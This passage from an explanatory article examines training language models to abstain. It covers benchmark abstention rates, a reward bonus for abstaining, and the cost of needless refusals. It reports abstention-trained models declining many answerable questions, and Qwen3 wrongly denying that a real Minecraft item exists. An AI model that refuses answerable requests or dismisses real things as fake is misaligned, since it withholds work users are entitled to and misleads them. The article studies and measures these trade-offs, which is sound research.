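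| Unclear intent | 84.3% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Opinion | 92.9% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Missing context (maths) | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 59.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Out-of-date facts | 35.7% | 73.2% | 19.6% |

All three models still answered about a third of the maths problems that lacked necessary information. They never abstained on the solvable problems in that set, so they could have been more cautious. Judging by the percentages, each set probably had only about 14 to 56 unanswerable questions, so small differences between models mean little. Stronger models have come out since.

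### What the training should reward

Pan and colleagues also propose a way to train models to abstain. A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the one-point penalty described earlier, under which a model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Their method adds a bonus for abstaining of

1 − 2p

where p is the share of the model's attempts at that question that were right. The bonus is 1 if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this beat the simpler scheme on 17 of 31 datasets, which is not much more than half. On the maths problems with missing context, recall fell slightly, from 65.5% to 63.8%.

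A bonus based on right answers also works poorly when an input is missing but the answer is easy to guess. GPT-5.1 got 44% of the MicroVQA questions right without the images, so admitting that an image was missing would earn a bonus of only 0.12. If it guessed right 60% of the time, the admission would get a penalty of 0.2. OpenAI's approach avoids this problem because the developer removes the input and can reward the admission directly, even when a guess would have been right.

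### Needless refusals

Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search pages from the game's wiki as they stood in March 2025. Those pages contain the answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 are about features that were added to the wiki later.

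One small model trained to abstain did so on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Two other models trained to abstain showed the same pattern. None of the three was clearly better than ordinary models at balancing abstaining on unanswerable questions with attempting answerable ones.

The mix of training examples affects the balance between answering and abstaining. *Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests models on personalised questions using several kinds of media, varied the share of unanswerable examples in training. With none, models answered 43.0% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 0.6% of the unanswerable ones. With about equal numbers of each, the figures were 24.3% and 63.0%. With roughly six unanswerable examples for every ten answerable ones, models regained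 most of the lost correct answers and kept much of the gain in abstention.

Training agents to refuse can also reduce right answers only slightly, but the benefit can be small too. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), agents that search for answers got 53.0% of questions right and never refused. When refusals made up 20% of their training examples, they refused 13.1% of questions and got 51.2% right overall. Their accuracy on the questions they did answer rose to 59.5%. Rewarding refusals with a fixed bonus reduced the number of right answers far more.

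The image models trained to decline blank or wrong pictures had the same problem. Stopping whenever a probe flags an answer would also withhold correct answers. To catch 90% of Llama's hallucinations in the medical study, the probe would have to flag about 45% of all answers, including a third of the correct ones.

Models can also reject real things as fake. When Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and gave no protection. The armour exists, but it is newer than the wiki pages used in the test. The researchers count such denials separately from admissions of not knowing, because the model had no grounds for claiming that the item did not exist. When the models had no wiki pages, switching on reasoning significantly reduced how often 8 of the 13 models correctly abstained, and most of the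 lost abstentions became denials.

A model might likewise deny that a kettle launched last month exists if it has never seen the product's name. However, that test covered facts missing from the documents, and no one seems to have published how often models dismiss a real attached file as fake.

Because most requests include their files, even a small rise in needless refusals can outweigh the benefit of training. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 requests are missing their file, and training reduces how often the model invents the contents from 60% of those requests to 10%. That prevents 25 fabrications. If the model also starts refusing 1% of the requests that do include a file, it adds about 100 needless refusals. The training is worthwhile only if a fabrication does more than four times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is probably true of a medical diagnosis, but perhaps not of a kettle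 summary that the employee can request again. Software that prompts the user for a file only when the upload record shows none would avoid nearly all of those refusals, though it can't help when a file arrives without the information the user asked for.
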